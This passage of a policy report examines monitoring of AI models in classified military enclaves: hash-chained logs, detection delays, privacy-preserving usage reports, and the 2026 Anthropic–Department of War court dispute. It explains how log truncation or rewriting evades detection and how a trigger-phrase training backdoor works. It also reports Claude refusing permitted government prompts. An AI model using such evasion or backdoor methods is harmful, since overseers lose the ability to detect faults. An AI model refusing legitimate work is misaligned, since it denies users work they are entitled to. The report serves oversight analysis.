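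A *tamper-evident log* does not prevent this, but it can make it visible. It uses hashes, the short numbers that also serve to check a model's files after delivery, and links them in a chain:

1. The logging program begins with a fixed number as its starting hash.
2. When something happens, the program writes a new record, joins it to the previous hash, and calculates a hash of the two together.
3. It stores the new hash beside the record and uses it as the "previous hash" for the next one.
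4. To check the log, an inspector repeats the whole calculation from the start and compares the results with the stored hashes.

In symbols, with *r* for a record, *h* for a hash and ‖ for "joined to":

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

As a toy example, let the records be 12, 45 and 30, and let each "hash" be three times the previous hash plus the new record, keeping only the last two digits. Starting from 0, the hashes are 12, then 81 (3 × 12 + 45), then 73 (the end of 3 × 81 + 30 = 273). If someone later changes the 45 to 44, the second hash becomes 80 and the third becomes 70. Neither matches the hash stored in the log, so the inspector knows that the second record or something before it has changed. A forger could easily find another record that gives the same hash under this toy rule, but there is no publicly known practical way to do that with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

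The hashes don't reveal that a record has been deleted from the end of the log. If the administrator deletes the third record together with its hash, the log contains 12 and 45 with hashes 12 and 81. Every calculation is still correct, so the log looks as if the third event never happened. An administrator with enough access could also edit an early record and recalculate every hash from that point on, which takes a computer very little time.

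Keeping a copy of the latest hash somewhere else exposes both tricks. An inspector who wrote down 73 will see that the shortened log ends in 81 and the rewritten one in 70. The copy could be on a printed sheet in a safe, a disc that nobody can overwrite, or a computer under a different administrator. Each copy protects only the records that existed when it was made, so an enclave that copies the hash at midnight can still lose the following day's entries without a trace.

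A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, and nobody can work backwards from it to the text. An outward data diode could therefore send one to an outside party every day while the log stayed inside. Someone who knew the previous hash and could guess the latest record could confirm the guess, but the program can prevent this by adding a secret random number to each record. Months later, a cleared inspector could check the log against the hashes held outside and know that nobody had rewritten it. Security officers would still have to approve the transfer, but 32 random-looking bytes are much easier to approve than a file of conversations.

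The chain cannot show whether the program recorded every event. If someone switches logging off for an hour, the entries before and after the gap still link correctly. A simple precaution is to write an "all is well" record every minute, so that a gap is easy to see. It is harder to decide whether the model should stop answering when those records stop, and the military and safety engineers may well disagree about it.

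US rules do not clearly require a hash chain. Vought expects civilian agencies to reach a level at which their logs are "regularly hashed for veracity", and hashing each day's file separately seems to satisfy that. Separate hashes are weaker than a chain if they are stored on the same disk as the files, because whoever replaces a file can replace its hash too.

### How long a fault can go unseen

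Even a perfect log does no good until somebody reads it. Suppose that an enclave's logs leave for outside review every 30 days and the review takes 5 days. A fault that appears just before a transfer comes to light 5 days later, while one that appears just after a transfer has to wait the full 30 days first. If faults are equally likely on any day, then:

average delay = 30 ÷ 2 + 5 = 20 days

longest delay = 30 + 5 = 35 days

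With weekly transfers, the average falls to 8.5 days and the maximum to 12. Daily transfers lower the average only to 5.5 days, because the review then takes up nearly all of the time.

The fault also has to occur before anyone can find it. Take a failure that happens once in 10,000 prompts on average. The chance of getting through *n* prompts without seeing it is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a 95% chance of at least one failure, that figure has to fall to 5%:

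n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 29,956

So it takes about 30,000 prompts, which can be estimated by dividing 3 by the failure rate. An enclave that handles 5,000 prompts a day reaches that number in six days, while a public service that handles 10 million a day reaches it in less than five minutes.

Together, the two delays can leave a failure unnoticed for weeks. If the military sends out the first logs 30 days after installing a new model, the failure has very probably occurred by day 6, but the reviewers don't finish until day 35. By then the model has answered 175,000 prompts and failed 17 or 18 times.

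The public service has the disadvantage that more people run into each problem. At the same failure rate, it produces 1,000 failures a day, which is partly why its operators learn quickly. The enclave has fewer failures, but a single bad answer about a target could do more damage than thousands of bad answers about homework.

These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure they see, which is far too optimistic. If they recognise only half, the enclave needs 60,000 prompts, or 12 days. A classifier can help, but if it wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts, it will raise about 50 false alarms a day at 5,000 prompts a day, while the real failure occurs once every two days. A reviewer would have to read about a hundred false alarms for each real case, and might well stop looking carefully before the real one arrived.

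Users notice some failures themselves. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and found that it refused some of the agency's prompts. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem once it learned of it. People complain when a model refuses to do their work, but they are much less likely to complain about a wrong answer that fits what they already believed, or about a model that helps with something it should have refused.

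The calculation also uses the same failure rate for both services. A model reading secret files may fail in ways that public prompts never trigger, and the commercial service's ten million prompts a day would not reveal those failures.

### Readers inside the government

Someone other than the developer could be the outside reader of an enclave's records. If ten enclaves run the same model at 5,000 prompts a day each and pool their records, they reach 30,000 prompts in a little over 14 hours, while one enclave alone would take six days. The pooled records could stay at the same classification level, so nobody would need to declassify them. Part of what an enclave loses therefore comes from its separation from other enclaves, and the government could fix that without involving a company.

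Two presidential memoranda from June 2026 make this somewhat more likely. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action as needed. A log of logons and temperatures would cover operation, but outcomes are harder to monitor unless somebody examines the model's answers.

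The same memorandum ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems, with reporting requirements, by 3 September, though it is unclear whether the committee has published one. It also told defence and intelligence leaders to start exchanges of AI data and models across enclaves by early October. These are meant for shared mission applications, but they could also carry reports of failures.

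NSPM-12, the memorandum on security rules that followed a week later, called for new standards for reporting incidents. Agencies should have them in place by about 9 December 2026 if each step takes all the time allowed. Reports would go to the director of the National Security Agency or to senior government information officers, and AI developers are not listed as recipients.

These standards may miss many failures that worry AI researchers. In NSPM-11, the White House defines AI incident response in terms of degraded performance and lost or spilled data, including malfunctions and attacks. A model that readily helps an officer do something improper does not clearly fit this definition, because it may be working exactly as it did when it was delivered.

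### Reports without the conversations

The remaining option is to give the developer a statistical report on how people use the model, without revealing what anyone wrote. AI companies already do this with their commercial products, mainly to protect customers' privacy.

Anthropic's Clio is the best-known example. According to *Urania* (2025), a language model first summarises each conversation and removes private details, and the system then groups similar summaries into clusters and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy. A language model prompted to act as a privacy auditor also rates the results from 1 to 5. Researchers have applied Clio to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people use Claude for, so the method can produce useful information on a large scale.

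Its protection depends on a language model identifying what is private. *Urania* calls this protection heuristic, meaning that it isn't guaranteed. *CanaryBench* (2026) stress-tests summaries of this kind for leaks. An enclave could run a similar check by planting invented code names in invented conversations and searching the finished report for them. Finding none would be encouraging, but a model that reliably removes names and addresses might still leave in the name of a valley that is secret.

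*Urania* proposes a stronger method based on *differential privacy*, a mathematical limit on how much a report can reveal about any one record. Let D and D′ be two sets of conversations that differ in a single conversation, and let S be any set of possible reports. A method M satisfies the definition if:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

*Urania* adds random noise to limit how much any one conversation can affect its reports. With ε set to 1, adding or removing one conversation can change the probability of any report by a factor of at most about 2.7, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. *Urania* uses a language model to extract keywords, but the guarantee holds even if the model does this badly.

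The difficulty for safety work is that this protection hides rare things, and dangerous failures are usually rare. A textbook version of the method adds noise to the number of conversations on each topic and publishes the topic only if the result exceeds a threshold:

threshold = 1 + ln(1 ÷ 2δ) ÷ ε

With ε = 1 and δ at one in a million, the threshold is about 14. A failure that has happened three times would have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of appearing in the report. In the enclave with 5,000 prompts a day, a failure with a rate of 1 in 10,000 happens about 15 times in 30 days. It would appear in the monthly report only slightly more than half the time, even if the system put every case under the same heading.

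A more basic problem is that differential privacy protects individual conversations, while a military secret is often something that many conversations have in common. If 500 analysts ask about the same island in one week, the island will pass the threshold, and publishing it could reveal an operation without violating the privacy guarantee. A security officer would have to check every topic before release, which brings back the delay and loss of detail that the method was supposed to avoid.

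A more modest report would work better, covering only a short list of counts that the developer and the military agree on in advance, such as refusals, answers that cite a document the model never received, and prompts with a risk score above a certain level. Because the headings are fixed, they reveal nothing new and need no threshold. The noise is then small enough that, with ε = 1 for a single count, a true figure of 15 would appear as about 12 to 18 in 95% of reports. A longer list needs more noise to give the same overall protection, and the military might prefer to release rates instead of totals to hide busy months.

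Such a report would restore a useful part of what the enclave loses. A developer could see that a new version invents sources twice as often as the old one, and could warn the military or start work on a replacement. But the developer would not receive examples of the failures, and the report would count only those that the local software recognised. Someone with a clearance would still have to read the conversations to find kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated.

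## The case for leaving the model and its off switch to the military alone

If someone finds a dangerous fault in an enclave's records, somebody must still have the power to stop the model. The Department of War holds that this power belongs to the military and should not be shared with any supplier. Its 2026 dispute with Anthropic forced it to defend that view in court, and the rulings are the fullest public account of its reasons.

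### A commander's reasons

Commanders answer for what happens in an operation. If people die because a tool failed, the officer in charge may face an inquiry, Congress or a court martial, while the supplier risks a lawsuit or a lost contract. A supplier that can stop the tool can therefore make a decision that someone else will have to answer for. Todd Blanche, the acting Attorney General, wrote in an April 2026 social media post quoted by MeriTalk that control of military operations belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company".

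A shutdown does more harm during an operation than before it, because the staff have already planned around the model. Suppose a headquarters is using a model to sort incoming reports during a rescue under fire. If the staff had known they would have no model, they would have assigned ten more people to read the reports. When the model stops halfway through, those ten people are somewhere else. The supplier cannot see the battle and does not know how much harm a shutdown will do, even though it might think of shutting down as the cautious choice.

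A supplier that could alter the model remotely would be a bigger worry than one that could only shut it down. Staff notice at once when a model stops, and they can go back to reading the reports themselves. But if the model starts leaving out certain reports, they may keep trusting it for the rest of the operation.

Even a military that trusts its supplier has a reason to refuse a remote off switch. The supplier can stop a model inside an enclave only by sending in a signal, and an enemy who breaks into the supplier's servers, bribes an employee or steals the key that authenticates the signal could send it too. The enemy could perhaps send it to every enclave at once, and would choose the moment when losing the model did the most harm. Careful engineering can make such an attack harder, but the air gap rules it out only if it blocks the supplier's signals too.

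Some defenders of the department argue that a supplier does harm merely by having the power to interfere. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, objects to the "operational uncertainty" that arises when an essential AI supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. A planner who is unsure whether the model will be available tomorrow has to prepare a second plan without it, even if the supplier never interferes.

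### The memorandum of 2 March

The department made its written case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026, three days after Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, wrote it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the memorandum contained the government's entire rationale.

Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also warned of *drift*, in which Claude might get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He argued that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.

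His conclusion is mostly about Anthropic's behavior, and he described the risk as growing during the negotiations. In his account, the department could potentially manage the risk at first, but it grew when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when it asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Anthropic then took the argument to the press, and finally its leadership questioned the use of Claude during active military operations.

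The approval role would be the most serious of these if Anthropic had asked for one. Michael explained the charge in a later declaration to the court. He stated that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the company's limits. Anthropic was offering a way around its own rules, and the court found no evidence that it had wanted any other say in operations. Still, this is probably the department's best evidence, because a commander with minutes to decide would reasonably regard a compulsory phone call to a company as a veto.

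The veto would have been only contractual. If the commander had skipped the call, the department would have broken its contract, but Claude would have kept answering unless it refused.

The question about an operation is weaker evidence. It concerned the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, according to media reports that Anthropic filed in its second lawsuit. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an unsigned but detailed account of that case, quotes Michael as writing that the episode raised "material doubts as to whether they would cause their software to stop working". Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Michael did not identify anything the company had done to stop the use it questioned. An executive's remark to a contractor is a good reason to ask the company what it meant, but not evidence that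 the company could switch anything off.

The dispute was narrower than the two sides' public statements suggest. Hegseth told Anthropic on 24 February that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it. Two days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said publicly that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He added that Anthropic had never objected to particular operations or tried to limit its technology's use "in an ad hoc manner". By then Anthropic had agreed to give up most of its restrictions and was keeping two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It had also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

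### What Anthropic can and cannot do to a delivered model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found very little evidence to support the memorandum. The department's record did not describe, even in general terms, how a backdoor would work or how Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. The department also did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that it cannot access, alter or shut down a delivered model, or see the prompts.

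Michael's worry about drift has a similar answer. Drift is a real problem for systems that keep learning from new data, because what they learn on Tuesday can spoil what they did well on Monday. A deployed Claude model is static, so Anthropic can change its behaviour only by supplying a whole new model, which the department and its cloud hosts test first. The department's record did not explain why such tests would fail to catch drift or hidden bias. (How much they can catch is a fair question, but the department did not raise it there.)

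The department's conduct also fits poorly with a fear of sabotage. In the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth threatened either to designate Anthropic a security risk or to make it provide Claude without restrictions under the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply what the country needs. On 4 March, two days after the date on his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." In April, according to news reports cited by the court, the National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model.

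The department also gave itself six months to stop using Claude, during a war. It could answer that it had no replacement ready and had to accept the risk temporarily. That would reasonably explain the six months, but not the email or the interest in Mythos.

### From remote interference to tampering before delivery

By the summer the government had largely given up the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a running model. It told the court in California that it was instead concerned that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit the company's moral and policy views. *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War* (Parloff, 2026), a live account of a hearing on 30 July, describes the government as worried about undisclosed guardrails built into the product.

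The change may be smaller than it looks. The court's quotation of Michael's memorandum leaves out some words between "alter the behavior of the model" and "in the middle of" operations. The government's later filing puts the first phrase in quotation marks and follows it with "in advance". Michael probably mentioned both possibilities in March, and the government kept the one it could still defend.

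The version it kept is technically much stronger. "Backdoor" can mean a hidden way to connect to a system, which is useless against an enclave with no outside connection, or a hidden behavior that a model learns in training. A developer could create the second kind by adding training examples in which a rare phrase, perhaps the name of a country's radar system, always comes before a wrong answer. The model learns the link and behaves normally whenever the phrase is absent. This kind of backdoor needs no signal from outside, and testers who never type the phrase will probably not find it.

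There is no evidence that Anthropic has done this to the department or ever meant to. But neither an air gap nor a rule that only the military may hold the off switch would prevent it. Officers could switch the model off once they noticed the wrong answers, which might be some time after the first one had caused harm.

Developers also openly shape how their models behave. In its summary of the evidence, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how Anthropic trains Claude not to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and to follow a written "constitution" of broader principles, such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm. The effects of this training are stored in the model's weights, so they remain wherever the model is installed. The D.C. Circuit found that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped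 Claude from doing what government users asked.

The best-known case is the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose prompts Claude refused in 2025. The D.C. Circuit treated such refusals as part of the evidence that Claude might not perform when the department needed it. The California court pointed out that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that nothing in the record suggested malice or even carelessness. Both points are fair. Even a well-meant refusal would be a problem for an officer who needed an answer quickly. But the department used Claude Gov, so a refusal by the commercial model is weak evidence of what the department's own users would encounter.

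Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it had no backdoor or remote kill switch. The majority replied, in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The department can reject a new version and keep using the old one, which will work as well as before but fall further behind other countries' models every month. A developer's lasting power over a military customer therefore comes from the models it builds next, and sole control of the models already delivered does not reduce that power. The department can reduce it by having several suppliers, so that it can reject one company's new model and take another's.

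The new argument also applies to every developer, since any company that trains a model could tamper with it before delivery. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeal hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao said, "This is a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable". Both descriptions would fit the models that have replaced Claude. The government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, and then relied on trust to distinguish the company from its competitors.

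### Two designations and two rulings

The department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. Each law lets the department shut a supplier out of sensitive computer systems, but only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts because Congress sends all challenges under the newer law to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

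| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, by Judge Rita Lin | 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252, enacted after a 2010 Senate report on foreign supply chains | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions create the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, "or otherwise subvert" the system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, "or otherwise manipulate" the product |
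| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything. She found that the company did not meet the definition in Section 3252 and that the decision was arbitrary. The department had not recorded which less intrusive measures it considered, if any. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. Hegseth had gone beyond the designation by forbidding military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, and Lin found that no law gave him that power.

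Her ruling did not give Anthropic a veto. She called the department "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", so it could have let the contract end and bought from another company. The government lost because it also punished Anthropic.

In Washington, Katsas wrote for himself and Rao, and relied mostly on the broader wording of the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that a person can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It also held that Hegseth did not have to look for a narrower remedy, because he could reasonably prefer "a clean break" to a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, so the rulings are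 compatible on what the two laws mean.

The two rulings are much harder to reconcile on free speech. The D.C. Circuit held that the department excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin had drawn the opposite conclusion about the companion designation from largely the same events. She relied partly on the government's newer argument, reasoning that if the department feared secret tampering regardless of the contract's terms, Anthropic could not have escaped the designation by signing. This is a good point against the government, though Hegseth had told Anthropic it could avoid the designation by accepting the department's terms.

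The courts also differed on how far judges should second-guess the military. The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation. It weighed a limited financial loss to one company against "judicial management of how, and through whom" the department obtains AI during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Lin agreed that the government deserved deference on national security but found too little evidence to justify it.

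Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in September. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, she argued that Anthropic did not fit the law's definition of a supply chain risk. She reasoned that "manipulate" covers only acts meant to subvert or deceive, because it comes at the end of a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She concluded that Congress did not intend the law to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a page in a database of court cases, summarizes her as arguing that Anthropic did fit the definition, but this is almost certainly a mistake.

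Henderson's reading has the advantage of limiting the law's reach. Every large developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If "manipulate" covers any design choice that stops a product from doing what a customer wants, then all these developers are potential supply chain risks, and the Secretary can choose which to exclude. The majority can reply that Congress must have had a reason to write "any person" in 2018, when it already had a law that covered only adversaries. But "any person" only defines who can pose a risk, not what they have to do to pose one.

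Critics outside the court have mostly sided with Henderson. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority took the meanings of key terms from a dictionary when Congress's records point to different threats. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns of uncertainty for contractors, but CCIA is a technology trade association that had joined a brief on Anthropic's side.

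On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed rulings in favour of the executive, which is a small sample. The designation remains in force.

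### Who is left to object

Sole military control removes the supplier's veto, along with a party outside the chain of command that might notice misuse and try to stop it. The size of that loss depends on how much the supplier could notice. Inside an enclave, Anthropic could notice very little because it received neither the prompts nor the monitor's risk scores.

Anthropic could set conditions in advance and object in public. Because it refused, the public learned a good deal about what the department wanted from AI suppliers. In a brief supporting Anthropic, the ACLU and CDT (2026), two civil liberties groups, argued that a supplier's advocacy for limits on surveillance matters for this reason. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He meant this as a criticism, but it also suggests that few of the companies now on classified networks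 would speak up.

They have less reason to do so since the September ruling. Henderson warned that whichever company took Anthropic's place would have to agree to "the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". In the California case, 38 employees of AI companies told the court that the government's actions threatened open debate among the people who best understand how the technology could go wrong.

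The military has a strong argument that law, command and inspection already do this job better. Service members have a duty to refuse plainly illegal orders. Military lawyers advise commanders on targets. Inspectors general investigate abuses, and congressional committees can demand classified briefings. All of these people can get clearances, and an inspector inside the enclave can read the prompts that Anthropic cannot. They also answer to the public, directly or through those who appoint them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. A company also has its own interests. Anthropic had an agreement with the department worth up to $200 million, and another supplier in its position might have kept quiet to protect the money.

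The military is right that access to the evidence matters a lot. An inspector who can read the log is a better guard against misuse than a company that cannot. There is no public information on whether inspectors read these logs, or how often.

Their independence has limits, however. US law lets the Secretary of War halt an investigation by the department's inspector general if it would involve access to operational plans or intelligence and he decides that halting it is necessary for national security. The inspector general must then inform Congress within 30 days. So the official who decides how the military uses AI can also stop the main internal inquiry into that use.

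The law may also lag behind the technology. Amodei told the department that AI changes what is possible in surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If so, a lawyer could approve a use that Congress would have banned if it had foreseen it, and an inspector who checks only for illegality would find nothing wrong. The military can answer that Congress should change the law and that a company has no authority to fill the gap. That is right in principle, but Congress may take years to act, and the department can deploy a new model in three months.

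A lawyer can decide whether a use is legal, but a commander also needs to know whether the model is good enough for it, and lawyers have no special knowledge of that. In an email on 15 January, Amodei told Michael that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of how its own models behave, including their "edge cases, and failure modes", and were not meant to second-guess the department's expertise in running operations. Inspectors and commanders usually lack the understanding of a model that the people who trained it have.

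The department could ask for that advice without giving the developer any power to stop the model. A commander can listen to an engineer's doubts and still decide alone, much as commanders do with aircraft makers. This would keep the convincing parts of the department's argument: no remote switch for an enemy to steal, no phone call during a battle, and one person who answers for the result. But it works only if suppliers are willing to speak. Michael cited an Anthropic executive's question about a military operation as a reason to call the company a threat to national security, so the next supplier with a doubt may well keep it to itself.

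## The case for limits the developer keeps after delivery

A supplier that can only give advice has influence only if someone listens. Some developers want limits that stay in force after delivery, whether or not a commander agrees with them. Anthropic relied on a contract that ruled out two uses of Claude. OpenAI accepted a looser contract, but said in early 2026 that it would also run its own safeguards around the model and have security-cleared staff work with users.

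### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic already gave the department more freedom than it gave ordinary customers. By January 2026, its usage policy for military work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The department wanted every restriction removed, and on 9 January Hegseth ordered that any contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, for quite different reasons.

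The surveillance limit mainly addresses gaps in the law. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) pointed out that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. An investigator might need weeks to piece together one person's life from these records, and this has protected most people. Amodei argued that AI removes this protection because it can assemble the pieces "automatically and at massive scale". The court also recorded Anthropic's technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

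The weapons limit is mostly about reliability. Amodei did not object to the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine, and thought that even fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's leading models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, but it had not accepted.

A developer has a stronger case on the second argument because it has tested the model and knows its mistakes, though this argument weakens as models improve. Anthropic's position on surveillance was a political judgement, and its engineers have no special authority on political questions. Its best defence is that a company may refuse to sell something for a purpose it thinks wrong, provided the customer can buy elsewhere. Amodei accepted that the department could choose another supplier.

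Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the department used Claude, so if an officer had ignored the contract, the company would probably have learned of it from a journalist, if at all. The limits could still have had some effect inside the government, because a department lawyer reviewing a proposed use would have had to count a breach of contract against it.

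### What OpenAI's contract permits and forbids

OpenAI reached its agreement on 27 February, the day Hegseth announced the ban on Anthropic, and published parts of it a day later in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The company argued that the US military needs strong AI because its potential adversaries are adopting it too. It also wanted to calm the dispute, so it asked the department to offer the same terms to every AI company and opposed designating Anthropic a supply chain risk.

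OpenAI announced three "red lines" for its technology: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions about people, such as those a "social credit" system would make. The contract language it published is less strict. The department may use the system "for all lawful purposes", and the exceptions are conditional.

The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This clause has no effect where none of them requires it. The main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department largely decides what is appropriate. No law bans lethal autonomous weapons in war, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth. The clause on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because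 it covers only decisions that already need a human's approval.

OpenAI's better argument is that the agreement covers only models in the cloud, while a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A drone that has to keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio does need an onboard model, but a drone with a working link could take its targets from a model in a data centre. The restriction therefore makes it harder to use the models in autonomous weapons but doesn't rule it out.

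The original surveillance clause barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. On 2 March OpenAI and the department added a ban on the system being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of Americans. The ban expressly covers personal data that the government buys, which was Amodei's example. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement. As written, this comes close to what Anthropic had asked for. But the ban covers only intentional surveillance, so an analyst who collects Americans' replies while studying foreign messages might not be in breach.

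The government could also change the rules the contract refers to. OpenAI answered that its contract cites laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text supports this for Directive 3000.09, which it cites by date. But it gives no date for "Department policy" or "applicable DoD directives", and a court could reasonably take those to mean whatever policy is in force at the time.

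OpenAI put more weight on its technical safeguards than on these clauses. It claimed full discretion over its "safety stack" (the filters, classifiers and other protective software around the model). It would run and update the classifiers itself, with cleared engineers and safety researchers "in the loop". OpenAI could end the contract if the department broke the terms.

### Whether the arrangement still stands

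OpenAI was one of the eight companies in the department's announcement of 1 May, but the department did not publish the terms. In September, The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) reported on over 400 pages of contract papers released through a lawsuit. An OpenAI amendment dated 27 February lets the company's engineers work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. The government blacked out all of the amendment's "System Oversight" section. The papers for Google and xAI had no such section, but that is weak evidence that those companies lack similar terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for their classified-network contracts.

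One version of the contract seems to point the other way. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that it asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted that version. OpenAI replied that the text was an early draft, that it had rejected the phrase and that the department had removed it. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. Outsiders can't settle the question without the final text. The question matters because refusals trained into the weights keep working even when nobody is running a classifier.

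OpenAI told The Intercept in September that its red lines were still in the signed agreement, which is good evidence that the company considers the arrangement to be in force. There is no comparable public evidence that its classifiers are running on a classified network, or that anyone reads their output.

### Google's terms

Google reached its own classified agreement in late April. The reported terms give it much less control than OpenAI claims to have. According to The Information, as summarised by CGTN (2026), Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request and has no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions.

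The same account quotes a clause under which the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". "Should not" is weaker than "shall not", and the oversight condition may apply to surveillance as well as weapons. If so, the clause would permit mass surveillance with a responsible officer in charge. However, it mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published text does not.

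Google has not confirmed any of this, and the phrase "any lawful government purpose" comes from one anonymous source, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A source, possibly the same one, also confirmed the "all lawful use" standard to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, publicly criticised the missing veto and the promise to modify filters.

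| | Anthropic, before the ban | OpenAI, by its own account | Google, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans | None on a mass scale, perhaps unless humans oversee it |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent control of autonomous weapons where the rules require a human | None without appropriate human oversight |
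| Safety filters | Anthropic cannot change them after delivery | OpenAI decides | Google adjusts them on request |
| Monitoring | Risk scores that Anthropic cannot see | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates | Unknown |

### What it takes to run a classifier in an enclave

OpenAI gave few technical details, but any developer running classifiers on a classified network will need computing power, people with security clearances, a way to bring in updates, and some authority to act on the results.

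Computing power is the easiest to provide. A model does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. Suppose a user sends 3,500 tokens to a model with 400 billion parameters, which replies with 500, while a classifier with 8 billion parameters reads the whole exchange once:

main model: 4,000 × 2 × 400 billion = 3,200 trillion operations

classifier: 4,000 × 2 × 8 billion = 64 trillion operations, or 2% as many

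To stop a dangerous answer halfway, the classifier has to read while the model is still writing. If it rereads from the beginning after every 50 tokens, it makes ten passes over an average of 3,775 tokens, and its share rises to about 19%. Software that saves the work from earlier passes can bring this back to nearly 2%.

People are harder to find. Reviewing 50 false alarms a day at ten minutes each would take more than eight hours. If the developer wants someone on duty around the clock, that is 168 hours a week, or at least four full-time people before allowing for holidays. They all need clearances and permission to see the particular material. The government grants both, so it controls the access of the people meant to check on it.

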